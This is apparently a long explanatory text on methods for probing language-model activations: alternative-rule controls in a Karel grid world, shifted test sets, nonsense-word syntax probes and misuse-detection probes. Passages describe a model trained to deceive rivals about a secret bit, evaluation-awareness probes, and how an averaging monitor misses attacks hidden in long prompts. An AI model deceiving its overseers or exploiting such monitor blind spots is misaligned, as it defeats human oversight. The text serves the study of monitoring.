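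Jin and Rinard trained a transformer with 350 million parameters on 500,000 random programs in a simplified version of Karel, a teaching language for steering a robot around a grid. The programs were six to ten commands long and had no loops or conditions, so each command led to exactly one new state. Each program followed five pairs of 8×8 grids that showed the world before and after the program ran. The text did not include the states in between. By the end of training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of grids.

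While the model wrote these programs, Jin and Rinard recorded its activations, averaged over the layers, and executed the commands one by one to obtain the true states. Their probes predicted the robot's direction, its position relative to the start, and whether an obstacle was directly ahead. The score is the geometric mean of the three accuracies,

score = (direction × position × obstacle)^(1/3).

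The "current" state in their results is the one that follows the command the model is about to write.

Recall from the training text cannot fully explain the probes' success. Every training program had at least six commands, so the results of shorter programs never appeared in the text. An MLP probe with one hidden layer still predicted the robot's direction after one to five commands with 76% to 80% accuracy. This does not rule out the possibility that the probe learned to execute the commands itself.

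### One program under three rules

To test for that, Jin and Rinard defined two alternative rules. One swaps left and right turns, and the other, which they call adversarial, changes the meaning of every command.

| Command | Real rule | Swapped turns | Adversarial rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| pickMarker | pick up a marker | pick up a marker | turn right |
| putMarker | put down a marker | put down a marker | turn left |
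| turnRight | turn right | turn left | move forward |
| turnLeft | turn left | turn right | turn right |
| move | move forward | move forward | turn left |

Suppose the robot starts at (0, 0), facing north, with no obstacles nearby, and the program is turnRight, move, turnLeft, move. The next table gives its direction and position after each command, with the position in steps east and north.

| After | Real rule | Swapped turns | Adversarial rule |
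|---|---|---|---|
| turnRight | east, (0, 0) | west, (0, 0) | north, (0, 1) |
| move | east, (1, 0) | west, (−1, 0) | west, (0, 1) |
| turnLeft | north, (1, 0) | north, (−1, 0) | north, (0, 1) |
| move | north, (1, 1) | north, (−1, 1) | west, (0, 1) |

Jin and Rinard recomputed the states of every program in this way and trained new probes to predict them from the original activations. Both alternatives only reassign actions the robot could already perform, and the commands still combine in the same order. If the activations held only a record of the text, a new probe should therefore be able to learn to execute it under either alternative about as well as under the real rule.

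The scores for the current state, in percent, were lower under both.

| Probe | Real rule | Swapped turns | Adversarial rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| MLP with one hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| MLP with two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Jin and Rinard concluded that the activations could not be just a record of the text. The order of the scores also fits their view that the model represented the real states. A probe can often turn a real state into its counterpart under swapped turns by reflecting the robot's path, but the adversarial states have no such simple relation to the real ones.

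The alternative scores are still fairly high. The larger MLP reached 76.1% on adversarial states, which we would not expect the model to represent. Some of that accuracy may come from guessing common states, but the probe was probably also doing some of the execution. The control therefore rules out the claim that the probe did all of the execution, but it doesn't show that the model did all of it.

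The statistical evidence is also weaker than the paper's wording suggests. Jin and Rinard saved the model about every 5% of training. Using the snapshots from the second half, they tested whether the gap between the real and alternative scores grew as the model wrote correct programs more often. With swapped turns and the smaller MLP, the model's success rate explained 61% of the variation in the gap for the current state (p = 0.012). The trend was not significant for the states one and two commands earlier (p = 0.125 and 0.190). These tests use only about ten snapshots of a single training run, and neighbouring snapshots resemble each other, so the p-values are probably too small.

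Early in training, the probes scored well even though the model's programs were repetitive and mostly wrong. The gap for swapped turns was close to zero then, which Jin and Rinard take as a sign that their control can detect when the probe has learned the task by itself. That interpretation is reasonable for the phase as a whole, but at one point the model answered every specification with nine pickMarker commands. Swapping left and right doesn't change such a program, so the gap had to be zero at that point.

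### When a lower score is evidence about the model

A probe's score may drop under a new rule because the new rule is harder to learn. Under the real rule, two of the five commands only handle markers and leave the robot's direction and position unchanged, whereas under the adversarial rule four turn the robot and the fifth moves it. A probe that worked out the robot's state from the commands alone would then have more changes to track, so part of the 12-point drop for the smaller MLP could be unrelated to what the model represents.

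Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, set out conditions that exclude this explanation. They observe that the rule of the world affects a probe's score in three ways. It shapes the text the language model trains on, supplies the labels for training the probe, and supplies the labels for testing it. Only the first effect bears on what the language model learned.

Let acc(A, B) be the expected accuracy when the language model trains on text from a world with rule A and the researcher trains and tests the probe under rule B. What the researcher wants to know is how much worse a probe for the real states would do if the model had learned from a different world:

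effect of training = acc(real, real) − acc(alternative, real).

Measuring this directly means training a second language model, which is very expensive for a large one. It is much cheaper to keep the model and train a second probe, which gives

mediated score = acc(real, real) − acc(real, alternative).

The two differences are not the same, but the mediated score can stand in for the effect of training if the alternative rule is a valid baseline. Jin and Rinard require two inequalities:

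acc(alternative, alternative) ≥ acc(real, real)

acc(real, alternative) ≥ acc(alternative, real).

The alternative rule must be at least as easy to probe as the real rule, both when the model's training matches the probe's labels and when it does not. Under their proposition, if these conditions hold and the mediated score is positive, the effect of training is also positive.

By the condition on mismatched rules, acc(alternative, real) is no larger than acc(real, alternative), so subtracting acc(alternative, real) from acc(real, real) leaves at least as much as subtracting acc(real, alternative). The mediated score is therefore a lower bound on the effect of training. By the condition on matching rules, it is also a lower bound on the effect in the opposite direction, acc(alternative, alternative) − acc(real, alternative), so the conclusion does not depend on which world is the baseline.

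An invented example with accuracies in percent shows why the conditions are needed.

| Case | acc(real, real) | acc(real, alternative) | acc(alternative, real) | acc(alternative, alternative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid baseline | 70 | 62 | 60 | 71 |
| Harder alternative | 70 | 62 | 70 | 62 |

The mediated score is 70 − 62 = 8 points in both cases. With the valid baseline, the effect of training is 70 − 60 = 10 points. With the harder alternative, it is 70 − 70 = 0, because the probe recovers the real states equally well from either model. A study that relied on the 8-point gap there would report a false positive.

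Both inequalities involve a model trained in the alternative world, but the method is meant to make training that model unnecessary. Researchers therefore have to argue that the inequalities hold instead of measuring them. One argument relies on symmetry. If programs are random and all commands are equally common, a world with left and right swapped is the original world with two command names exchanged. An untrained network has no bias toward either name, so both inequalities should hold as equalities. This argument fails for the adversarial rule, under which two commands turn the robot right, two turn it left and none handles markers.

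The formal method changes both the labels and the text to what they would have been if the world had followed the other rule. In the grid world, the text includes the final grid. In the earlier experiment, the prompts still showed the grids that the real rule produces. A record of such a prompt would reveal where the robot ends up under the real rule but not under an alternative, which could have given the probes for the real states an unfair advantage.

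### States that the training data leave open

Even a model that learns perfectly from its training text may be unable to determine some of a program's intermediate states. In Jin and Rinard's example, a program makes a robot put down a marker and then turn right, and the text shows only the first and last grids. Under the obvious rule, the robot is still at its starting point after the first command, with a marker beneath it. But the same grids would result if putMarker made the robot jump to a random place and turnRight made it return, put down a marker and turn right.

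They call a state "bound" if every candidate rule that fits the training data gives it the same value, and "free" if at least two such rules give it different values. In the example, the middle state is free. It would become bound if the training data also showed the result of putMarker by itself, because the jumping rule would then no longer fit. The classification also depends on which candidate rules the researcher allows, and allowing more can turn bound states into free ones.

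Training and testing the probe on different sides of the split gives four measurements.

| Probe trained on | Tested on bound states | Tested on free states |
|---|---|---|
| Bound states | Deductive knowledge: how well a probe can read states that the data determine | Inductive bias: whether a probe for determined states also works on undetermined ones |
| Free states | Deductive bias: whether a probe for undetermined states also works on determined ones | Inductive knowledge: how well a probe can read states that the data leave open |

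Measuring inductive bias is the most informative about how the model generalises. The researcher trains the probe only on states that the data determine, then checks whether it also gives the real rule's answer where the data allow several answers. Jin and Rinard found positive mediated scores in this test and concluded that the model's representations generalise to unfamiliar sequences of commands.

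A low score on free states is harder to interpret. The researcher labels them by the real rule, although nothing in the training text favours it over the other rules that fit. A model that learned one of those other rules would score badly even if it represented a complete and consistent set of states. The low score would show that the model does not represent the real rule's states in those cases, but concluding that it represents no states could be a false negative.

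Raw accuracy is a poor way to compare these measurements because some are easier for the probe than others. In one comparison with the same kind of probe, raw accuracy was about 52% on the first measurement and 48% on the second. Under the alternative rule, the probe reached about 48% on the first and 36% on the second, so the mediated scores were about 4 and 12 points. By raw accuracy, the model seems to contribute slightly more to the first measurement, but the mediated scores give better evidence of a contribution to the second. They don't prove that the contribution to the second is larger, because each score is only a lower bound and the true effect on the first could exceed 12 points.

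### A null result from swapping left and right

When Jin and Rinard used swapped turns as the alternative rule in *Latent Causal Probing*, the mediated score was close to zero. They attribute this to the original and alternative rules producing similar labels, and warn that a null result from one valid baseline is not enough to reject the hypothesis that the model learned the states.

The similarity is easy to work out for the robot's direction. Let d₀ be its starting direction, counted in clockwise quarter turns from north, and let r be the number of right turns minus the number of left turns so far. Its direction is then

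real rule: d₀ + r

swapped turns: d₀ − r,

where four quarter turns bring it back to the same direction. The two differ by 2r, which is a whole number of full circles whenever r is even. The directions therefore agree after any even number of turns, which covers about half of all states in long random programs. After an odd number of turns, they are exactly opposite.

Swapping the turns has a similar effect on the robot's position. Without obstacles, it reflects the robot's path across the line of its starting direction. The robot's distance forwards or backwards along that line stays the same, but its sideways steps are reversed. A probe that can read the real state and the starting direction therefore has enough information to calculate the swapped state.

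A model trained in the mirrored world would therefore have learned states that predict the real ones almost as well. Training has little effect relative to that world, so a mediated score near zero is correct. The false negative comes from treating the score as a comparison with a model that has learned no states.

The earlier study had found small differences for the same swap, of 5.9 points with the linear probe, 2.3 with the smaller MLP and 1.7 with the larger one. The gap shrank as the probes became more powerful, which is expected if stronger probes are better at converting real states into mirrored ones. It was also close to zero after one command and grew over the next four, as the two paths had more chances to diverge.

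These small gaps nearly disappeared in another of Jin and Rinard's experiments. They replaced the output grids in the prompts with empty ones and had the model process the original programs instead of writing its own. For the current state, swapping the rule then lowered the linear probe's score by 0.4 points, the smaller MLP's by 0.1 and the larger MLP's by 0.2. The advantage of the real rule in the main experiment may therefore have depended partly on the output grids. But the change also gave the model prompts unlike any in its training data, which could have weakened its representation of the states.

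In the same experiment, the smaller MLP scored 62.3% under the real rule and 50.2% under the adversarial one. A researcher who had tried only swapped turns would have found almost no gap, rather than this one of 12 points. The larger gap isn't conclusive either, because the adversarial rule may simply be harder. The gap did grow as the model learned to write correct programs, and a changing mix of programs cannot explain that growth, because the programs for this test stayed the same. But if a record of the commands became easier to read during training, it could have raised accuracy more under the easier rule.

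A better alternative rule would be as easy to probe as the real one but produce states that are hard to convert into the real ones. For the grid world, the natural candidates are other one-to-one reassignments of the five commands. For example, a rule could swap the meanings of the commands for moving forward and picking up a marker, which would be a valid baseline by the same symmetry. The robot would then stop at different points, and no simple reflection would recover its real path. Using several such rules would also reduce the chance that one unlucky choice hides the effect.

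### From the grid world to larger models

The method needs a known process that generates the text, because a researcher has to compute every hidden state under the real rule and determine what the text would have been under another. This is straightforward for synthetic programs but rarely possible for ordinary language. Jin and Rinard doubt that an alternative rule for parts of speech can be stated, since it is unclear what English would look like if "dog" were an adverb. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks can give "dog" a new tag, but this changes only the label and provides no valid baseline.

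Jin and Rinard ran their tests only in the grid world, as did Jin (2024), *On the Acquisition of Formal Semantics in Statistical Models of Language*, a doctoral thesis that brings the two methods together. So far, research on larger models has mostly adopted the question or parts of the design. For instance, *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) cites the work and uses linear probes to look for properties of programs in the activations of coding agents, comparing the scores with a random baseline of 0.5. Beating that baseline shows that the activations carry relevant information, but activations that only record the code could also beat it.

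Real programming languages would suit the control, because researchers can execute a program under changed rules. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 leading language models this way, without probes. The models received programs in a small version of C, along with formal rules for executing them. One version of the rules swapped the meanings of familiar operators, so that "+" meant subtraction and "−" meant addition. Accuracy in predicting a program's final state reached 90% under the standard rules and fell by as much as 40 to 60 points with altered meanings and more complex programs.

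The drop suggests that these models relied much more on the usual meanings, which would make swapped operators a promising alternative rule for probing. The drop doesn't show whether the models represented the program's states internally, because the study measured only their answers. Unlike in Jin and Rinard's design, the new rules were part of the prompt, so they would have changed the activations as well as the correct answers.

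It is also hard to be sure that a large model has not learned the alternative rule. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained small transformers on variants of the board game Othello. In ordinary Othello, a player flips the whole line of an opponent's pieces caught between two of their own. In one variant, only the two outermost pieces of the line flip, so the same moves can produce a different board. A network trained on both games predicted the legal moves almost perfectly in each, scoring 0.991 and 0.983 on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is the best possible prediction.

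Linear probes could read the board of either game from such networks, and in the early and late layers the probes' directions for the two games were very similar, with a cosine of about 0.95. If a researcher treated one game as the real rule and the other as the alternative, the gap might well be close to zero because the network had learned both. The same could happen with large language models, which have read about many conflicting conventions, such as programming languages that count from zero and others that count from one.

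*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) came closer to the original control by labelling the same activations according to different rules, in models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The prompt gave the model a secret bit, which it was supposed to report truthfully to an ally and flip for a rival. One set of labels recorded the true bit, and another recorded the answer the model was supposed to give.

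The two sets of labels are identical for allies, so a probe trained only on conversations with allies would be the same with either set. An alternative-rule control on those conversations would give a gap of exactly zero. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. It is an extreme case of the similarity that made swapped turns uninformative, and more data from allies would not help.

For rivals, the labels are always opposite, so the probe's two AUROCs must add up to one:

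AUROC for the true bit + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1.

One version of Gemma-2-9B was trained with reinforcement learning to deceive rivals every time. At its final layer, the probe trained on allies had a mean AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit. Someone who took it for a truth probe might conclude that the model had stopped representing the truth, but the same scores give an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer.

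Jayabahu then trained probes for the true bit on allies and rivals together, so that the two sets of labels no longer agreed. These probes had an AUROC of 1.000 on rivals, which shows that the true bit was still readable. Separating the rules may not account for the whole improvement, because the new probes also had about twice as many examples, including labelled conversations with rivals. The prompt stated the bit, so the probes may have found a retained copy of it rather than a judgement about what is true.

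The activations can also encode more than one of these properties at once. A version of Mistral-7B had to answer with one of two letters, whose meanings changed at random from trial to trial. Final-layer probes trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000 for the true bit and 0.975 for the letter the task prescribed. Comparing these scores would show almost no gap, even though the probes could read the true bit perfectly on the test data.

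## Building controls for a shifted test set

A shifted test set can separate a cue from the target property when the two occur together in the training data. But the shift can also affect the baseline or the control task, so a comparison that was fair on unshifted data can become misleading.

### Breaking one cue at a time

To build a shifted test set, a researcher picks a suspected cue and changes the data so that the cue no longer predicts the label, keeping everything else as similar as possible.

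| Suspected cue | Change in the test data |
|---|---|
| Particular words | The same sentence structures with new vocabulary |
| Topic | A subject that does not occur in training |
| Format | The same content as free text instead of multiple choice, or the reverse |
| Length | The same request inside a much longer prompt |
| Language | Translations of the same items |
| Any cue that can occur with either label | A reversed link, so that the cue now goes with the opposite label |

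Reversing the link between a cue and the label most clearly separates a probe that follows the cue from one that detects the property. Suppose the cue matches a two-way label on 95% of the training items. A probe that follows the cue gets about 50% right on a balanced test set where the cue is unrelated to the label, but only 5% right on a test set where the cue matches the label on 5% of items. With the link reversed, even a small test set is enough to tell the two probes apart.

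*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* includes a reversed link of this kind. Its probes were trained to distinguish tests from real use in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The standard training data paired benchmark questions with ordinary chat messages, so format predicted the label perfectly. In the shifted test set, the real-use examples were chat messages that a language model had rewritten as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, and the tests were free-form opening lines from a dialogue benchmark. The table gives the percentage of prompts that the probes classified as tests.

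| Training data | Benchmark questions | Dialogue openings | Chat messages | Rewritten chat messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and chat messages | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| All four kinds | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The standard probe's classifications almost always matched the text's format. Length probably doesn't explain this, because the study selected chat messages with the same length distribution as the benchmark questions. Tone probably doesn't either, because when the language model made chat messages sound academic but kept their structure, the probe classified almost none of them as tests.

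Rewriting can introduce new cues. Some of the rewritten messages at first contained "Answer:" fields that the language model had filled in, and these answers hid part of the effect. The probe classified 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests before the fields were removed, and 94% to 95% afterwards.

Testing shifts both separately and together can reveal failures that neither approach would explain alone. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave models a list of entities, each with an obligation, followed by distracting text and a question about one entity. They flagged an answer as a likely error when a probe disagreed with it, and measured how much this improved AUROC over using the model's own confidence. For OLMoE-1B-7B, the improvement was 0.018 on familiar data, 0.039 with new vocabulary and 0.032 with new distracting prose, but −0.081 with both changes.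 For the other five models, the improvement stayed positive under every combination tested, so this may be a weakness of one poor detector rather than a general pattern.

A shift can also make the task harder instead of breaking a cue. In *Test Harder than You Train*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2021) tested probes on harder inputs than those in training. A drop in performance on such a test may reflect the harder inputs, so it is weaker evidence that the probe relied on a cue.

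### Keeping templates, pairs and sources together

A random split rarely produces a real shift. Suppose a dataset has 100 sentence templates, each filled in ten ways, and a random 80% of the sentences are used for training. A test sentence has an unfamiliar template only if the other nine sentences from that template are also in the test set. The chance of that is 0.2⁹, or about one in two million. To test whether a probe works beyond its training templates, the researcher has to assign whole templates to either training or testing.

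Matched pairs also have to stay on the same side of the train/test split. If "Paris is in France" (true) is in the training data and "Paris is in Spain" (false) is in the test data, a probe that has learned to associate "Paris" with truth will misclassify the test sentence. Its score can fall below chance even if the activations encode truth, as happened when the video study described earlier separated the two uses of a clip.

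When data come from several collections, it is often safest to hold out a whole collection for testing. *Latent Undertow* (2026) trained probes for a prompt's intent on 28 datasets and tested them on the 29th, repeating this for each dataset. The best probe's mean AUROC was 0.918 on the seven datasets that contained both classes, compared with 0.998 on familiar data. *Splytters* (2026), which presents a software library for making harder splits, describes similar methods from chemistry, such as dividing molecules by their core structure or training on older compounds and testing on newer ones.

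The format study did not take this precaution with its second probe. Each of the four kinds of prompt came from its own source or rewriting procedure, and the study tested the probe on a random fifth of the same mixture. The probe could therefore have learned to distinguish the four kinds and assign a label to each. This is a particular concern for the dialogue openings, since a single line of conversation contains little to suggest a test. The results show that a probe can separate the labels when format does not, but not that it detects evaluation in general.

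Removing overlap with the training data can shrink a test set considerably. Kramár and colleagues built long attack prompts by inserting short harmful requests into computer code. Of the 2,147 prompts, 1,711 matched requests in the short training data. They kept only the other 436 for a clean test, because success on the matching prompts could have come from recognising a familiar request in a new setting.

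### Parsing Jabberwocky

Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, used a vocabulary shift to test the claim that language models such as BERT encode syntax. Probes could recover much of a sentence's grammatical tree from these models, which many researchers took as evidence for the claim. But meaning also helps to predict grammar. In a sentence with "dog", "bone" and "ate", a probe could guess that the dog is the subject without using the sentence's structure.

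The researchers took the test sentences of an English treebank, a collection of sentences with their grammatical trees, and replaced many of the content words with invented ones. The new sentences resemble Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky", where "slithy toves" is clearly an adjective and a noun. To make the invented words, they added regular endings to a manually checked list of plausible English non-words, which gave 1,361 word forms. Each invented word had to match the detailed grammatical category of the word it replaced, such as plural noun or present participle. They kept words such as "the" and "of", along with each sentence's tree.

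The Jabberwocky sentences keep the original word order and syntax tree, which removes two other possible causes of a lower score. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) found that syntactic probes become less accurate when linked words are further apart or deeper in the tree. New sentences on another topic could differ from the originals in both respects.

Maudslay and Cotterell trained two probes on 9,444 ordinary sentences, using activations from the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. Both probes estimate the number of steps between two words in the sentence's syntax tree. In "the old dog barked", "old" is one step from "dog" and two from "barked". The structural probe learns these distances directly, and its score is the rank correlation between predicted and true distances. The perceptron probe learns distances that produce the right tree when an algorithm links all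 the words with the smallest total distance, and its score is the percentage of correct links.

They compared the probes with several baselines:

- The path baseline links every word to the next one.
- The majority baseline uses the most common links for sentences of the same length.
- The embedding baseline applies the probe to the model's layer zero.
- The fastText baseline applies the probe to static word vectors combined with information about position.

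The majority baseline is stronger than it may seem, because a five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees if links have neither direction nor labels, and some of those trees are much more common than others. Adding directions and 36 possible labels would raise the number to just over a billion.

BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 all scored lower on the Jabberwocky sentences, which contain invented words, with both probes. With the perceptron probe, scores fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points, but the models still beat every baseline, and BERT was 20.4 points ahead of fastText. With the structural probe, BERT's lead over the majority baseline fell from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the path baseline's 0.584.

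The majority and path baselines ignore the words, so their scores are identical on both test sets. BERT's lead shrank by 0.041 because its own score fell by 0.041, and the baseline can't show how much of that fall to expect from strange words alone. The smaller lead therefore does not show that about half of BERT's apparent knowledge of syntax was really knowledge of meaning. GPT-2's position below the path baseline is hard to interpret for the same reason, since strange words could lower GPT-2's score but not the baseline's.

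The way the invented words were split into tokens may also explain part of GPT-2's poor result, although the study did not test this. Language models tend to split unfamiliar words into several tokens, and the study gave the probe only the vector of the first. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its vector for the first piece of "provicated" cannot reflect the "-ed" at the end. BERT and RoBERTa process text in both directions, so their vectors for the first piece can include information about the ending.

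Maudslay and Cotterell warn that the fall "may reflect a weakness of the syntactic probes" rather than of the models. A probe trained on ordinary sentences tends to use meaning because meaning helps there, so its failure without meaning doesn't show that the activations lack syntax. The study supports the narrower conclusion that these probes did not isolate syntax. To answer the question about the models, the researchers would have had to train the probes on Jabberwocky sentences as well, but they did not have enough invented words.

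Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models*, avoided that shortage by using real words. They replaced words with others that had occurred in the same grammatical context, which produced nonsense such as "Mr. Vinken is growth without Elsevier Hills". They altered both training and test sentences, drawing the replacements for each from separate parts of the treebank. Probes for grammatical phrases still performed well with all four models, which suggests that the models encode some syntax that does not depend on plausible meaning.

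### When a control stops working

After a shift, a probe looks worse against a baseline whose accuracy cannot fall, and better against a control whose accuracy has to fall. For example, if training and test share no words, accuracy on Hewitt and Liang's random-tag control task can't rise above chance, as the formula for the task's ceiling implies. Selectivity is then just accuracy on the real task minus a constant.

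On familiar data, a probe might get 97% of the real tags and 71% of the random ones right, for a selectivity of 26 points. On entirely new words, it might get 60% of the real tags right, while its accuracy on the control drops to 13%, the rate for always guessing the most common tag. Selectivity rises to 47 points even though the probe does much worse on the real tags. Any probe that does well on the new words will look selective, so selectivity there doesn't measure its capacity to memorise. Jabberwocky sentences keep words such as "the", so the control's ceiling would be above chance, but the distortion would be similar.

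Word-count baselines have the same problem, because they learn a weight for each word in the training set and have none for new words. If every word in the test set is new, all texts get the same score and the AUROC is exactly 0.5. The probe's lead over that baseline then shows only that the probe can respond to unfamiliar words.

A useful control therefore needs a rule that applies to both the training data and the shifted test data. For invented words with ordinary endings, the researcher could draw a random tag for each ending instead of each word. If every word ending in "-ed" counts as a preposition, a probe that memorises this rule can also apply it to "provicated". Jin and Rinard could apply their alternative rules to both bound and free states because the rules define a result for any sequence of commands. A text baseline can use character sequences or fastText vectors, which include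 information about parts of words.

### Comparing two falls

If the baseline can respond to the shift, its fall gives some idea of how much the change would have hurt any classifier. The usual comparison is called difference-in-differences:

(probe in − probe out) − (baseline in − baseline out),

where "in" is the score on familiar data and "out" the score on shifted data. Suppose the probe falls from 90% to 75% and the baseline from 70% to 62%. The result is 15 − 8 = 7 points. This is also how much the probe's lead shrank, from 20 points to 13.

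A researcher can attribute those 7 points to something specific to the probe, such as reliance on a cue that the baseline does not use, only by assuming that the two scores would otherwise have fallen by the same amount. For Jabberwocky with the majority baseline, this means assuming that a probe for pure syntax would score just as well when the model reads invented words, which is hard to believe.

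Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2023) make a fairer comparison possible in *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*. In five languages, they replaced content words with other real words that fit the same grammatical context, then trained probes on the middle layers of multilingual BERT and on its embedding layer. The embedding layer represents each word without its context, so the replacements can affect this baseline. The scores are the percentage of words for which the probe found the right grammatical head (the word they depend on), and the last column is the probe's drop minus the baseline's.

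| Language | Middle layers, real sentences | Fall on nonsense | Embedding layer, real sentences | Fall on nonsense | Difference between falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 63.1 | 7.3 | 43.3 | 5.8 | 1.5 |
| English | 74.2 | 3.8 | 45.6 | 3.5 | 0.3 |
| French | 76.0 | 4.4 | 48.2 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| German | 84.4 | 3.4 | 49.7 | 5.5 | −2.1 |
| Russian | 75.4 | 3.2 | 46.6 | 3.3 | −0.1 |

In English, the probe's score fell 3.8 points and the embedding baseline's fell almost as much, so little of the probe's drop needs an explanation specific to the middle layers. Without the baseline, the drop would look like a sign that the probe relied on meaning. In German, the baseline fell more.

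Whether the baseline or the probe loses more depends partly on the scale. Arps and colleagues point out that a low score has less room to fall, which would make the baseline look too robust. The baseline lost a larger share of its original score than the probe did in all five languages, but it lost more percentage points in only two. The assumption that both would fall alike can't hold on both scales when the starting scores are so different, so it is safest to report the probe's and the baseline's scores on both test sets.

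The drop in score also depends on how carefully the researcher builds the shifted test set. When Arps and colleagues ignored grammatical relations and matched replacement words mainly by part of speech, the English score fell by 8.2 points instead of 3.8. The cruder replacements probably made more sentences ungrammatical as well as meaningless, and the original tree may no longer be correct for those sentences. Even with the better method, annotators judged only 78% of a small English sample to be grammatical.

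### Long prompts and the Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues listed the ways real traffic would differ from their training data and built a separate test for each. They left some of these differences out of training on purpose.

| Data | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short harmless prompts | yes | yes | yes |
| Short harmless questions about security | yes | no | yes |
| Harmless conversations about security | yes | no | yes |
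| Very long harmless prompts | no | no | yes |
| Short attacks | yes | yes | yes |
| Attacks spread over a conversation | yes | no | yes |
| Attacks inside very long prompts | no | no | yes |
| Attacks disguised by known jailbreaks | no | no | yes |
| Attacks disguised by another language model | no | no | yes |

Even the categories with three "yes" entries contain a shift. For example, none of the harmless validation prompts involve coding, but all of the harmless test prompts do.

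A shifted test set needs examples of both classes. One probe, which scores a prompt by its most suspicious tokens, missed none of the long attacks but also raised false alarms on 82.1% of the long harmless prompts. It was mostly flagging length, and a test set with only long attacks would have given it a perfect score.

A linear probe that averages over all tokens had the opposite weakness. It missed 13.7% of the short attacks and 99.1% of the long ones. Suppose a harmful request of 100 tokens has an average score of 5, and the other 899,900 tokens of a long prompt average −1. The score for the whole prompt is

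(100 × 5 − 899,900) / 900,000 ≈ −0.999,

which is almost the same as for harmless code. The request may be just as readable at its own tokens as before, but the average hides it.

The long attacks contain different requests from the short ones, so length is not the only thing that changed. A comparison with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which classified the prompts from their text, helps to separate the two. Flash caught 91.4% of short attacks and 93.9% of long ones, so the new requests were probably no harder to recognise. The attention probe trained on short prompts caught 90.0% and 12.1%. The difference-in-differences is

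(90.0 − 12.1) − (91.4 − 93.9) = 80.4 points.

Adjusting for the choice of scale could not plausibly remove a gap that large. This comparison is much more informative than the one with the majority tree, because here the baseline could have fallen but didn't.

### Removing a cue before the probe learns it

A shifted test can show that a probe learned the wrong thing, but it doesn't prevent this. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026) instead changed the training labels and used a shifted test to check whether that helped.

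In one study, researchers trained probes to predict whether a model's answer to a factual question was correct. If the labels are just "correct" and "wrong", a probe can exploit anything that correlates with correctness in the training set, such as answer length. To prevent this, the researchers added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to predict whether that word was accurate.

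| Answer | Added word | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | True | accurate |
| Correct | False | inaccurate |
| Wrong | True | inaccurate |
| Wrong | False | accurate |

With equal numbers of all four, half of the short answers are labeled "accurate" and half "inaccurate", and the same is true of the long answers. Neither length alone nor the added word alone therefore predicts the label.

Bhandari and colleagues trained their probes on the quiz collection TriviaQA, with no question appearing in both training and test data. They also tested the same probes on two other collections, HaluEval and PopQA. The table compares the AUROC of their four-class MLP probes with that of MLP probes trained on ordinary labels.

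| Model and labels | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b-it, four-class | 0.759 | 0.745 | 0.653 |
| Gemma-2-2b-it, ordinary | 0.769 | 0.654 | 0.541 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, four-class | 0.687 | 0.710 | 0.678 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ordinary | 0.752 | 0.694 | 0.642 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, four-class | 0.732 | 0.678 | 0.573 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary | 0.615 | 0.607 | 0.585 |

The four-class probes did better in five of the six shifted tests, but that count hides a difference between the models. For Gemma and Llama, the ordinary probes were ahead on TriviaQA and behind on the other two collections, and they fell by 0.08 to 0.12 more than the four-class probes. This fits the explanation that training on ordinary labels favors cues that don't transfer. Qwen's results don't fit it, because its four-class probe fell more than its ordinary one on both shifted collections. The four-class probe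 still scored higher on HaluEval, but only because it had started 0.116 higher.

The four-class probe uses different labels from the ordinary probe, and it also reads the activations at the added word instead of at the end of the answer. Either change could be responsible for the result.

Cues can also return in another form, as Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose 70% of short answers are correct and 70% of long answers are wrong. A probe could predict "accurate" for short answers followed by "True" and long answers followed by "False", and "inaccurate" otherwise. It would be right 70% of the time without detecting correctness. An MLP can combine two features in this way. If short answers are also more often correct in HaluEval and PopQA, the cue would still work after the shift. Adding a test set in which long answers are more often correct would help rule this out.

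### Choosing layers and thresholds in advance

A shifted test measures transfer only if the researcher has not used its labels to choose the probe. Kramár and colleagues trained each kind of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one of each kind with the lowest weighted error on the validation data. The attention probe chosen this way had a test error of 0.035, while the best of the 100 on the test data had an error of 0.018. Choosing that probe would have roughly halved the reported error, but nobody could have identified it without the test labels.

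Trying every layer on the shifted data and reporting the best one also partly fits the probe to that data. The temptation is greater with layers because those that look similar on familiar data can differ widely after a shift. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), probes that predict the quality of a Llama model's answers scored 0.58 at a middle layer and 0.52 at the last, on a scale where 0 is a random ranking and 1 a perfect one. When the probes were trained on a different task, they scored 0.25 and −0.05. Ravulapalli and colleagues chose the layer on separate validation trials, and their choice changed between repeated runs in 10 of their 16 models, so a layer chosen on the test trials would have scored well partly by chance.

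If familiar data are a poor guide for choosing the layer, the researcher can choose it on one shifted collection and run the final test on another. *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (2020) recommends several independent test sets regardless, or several deliberately biased splits if independent sets are not available.

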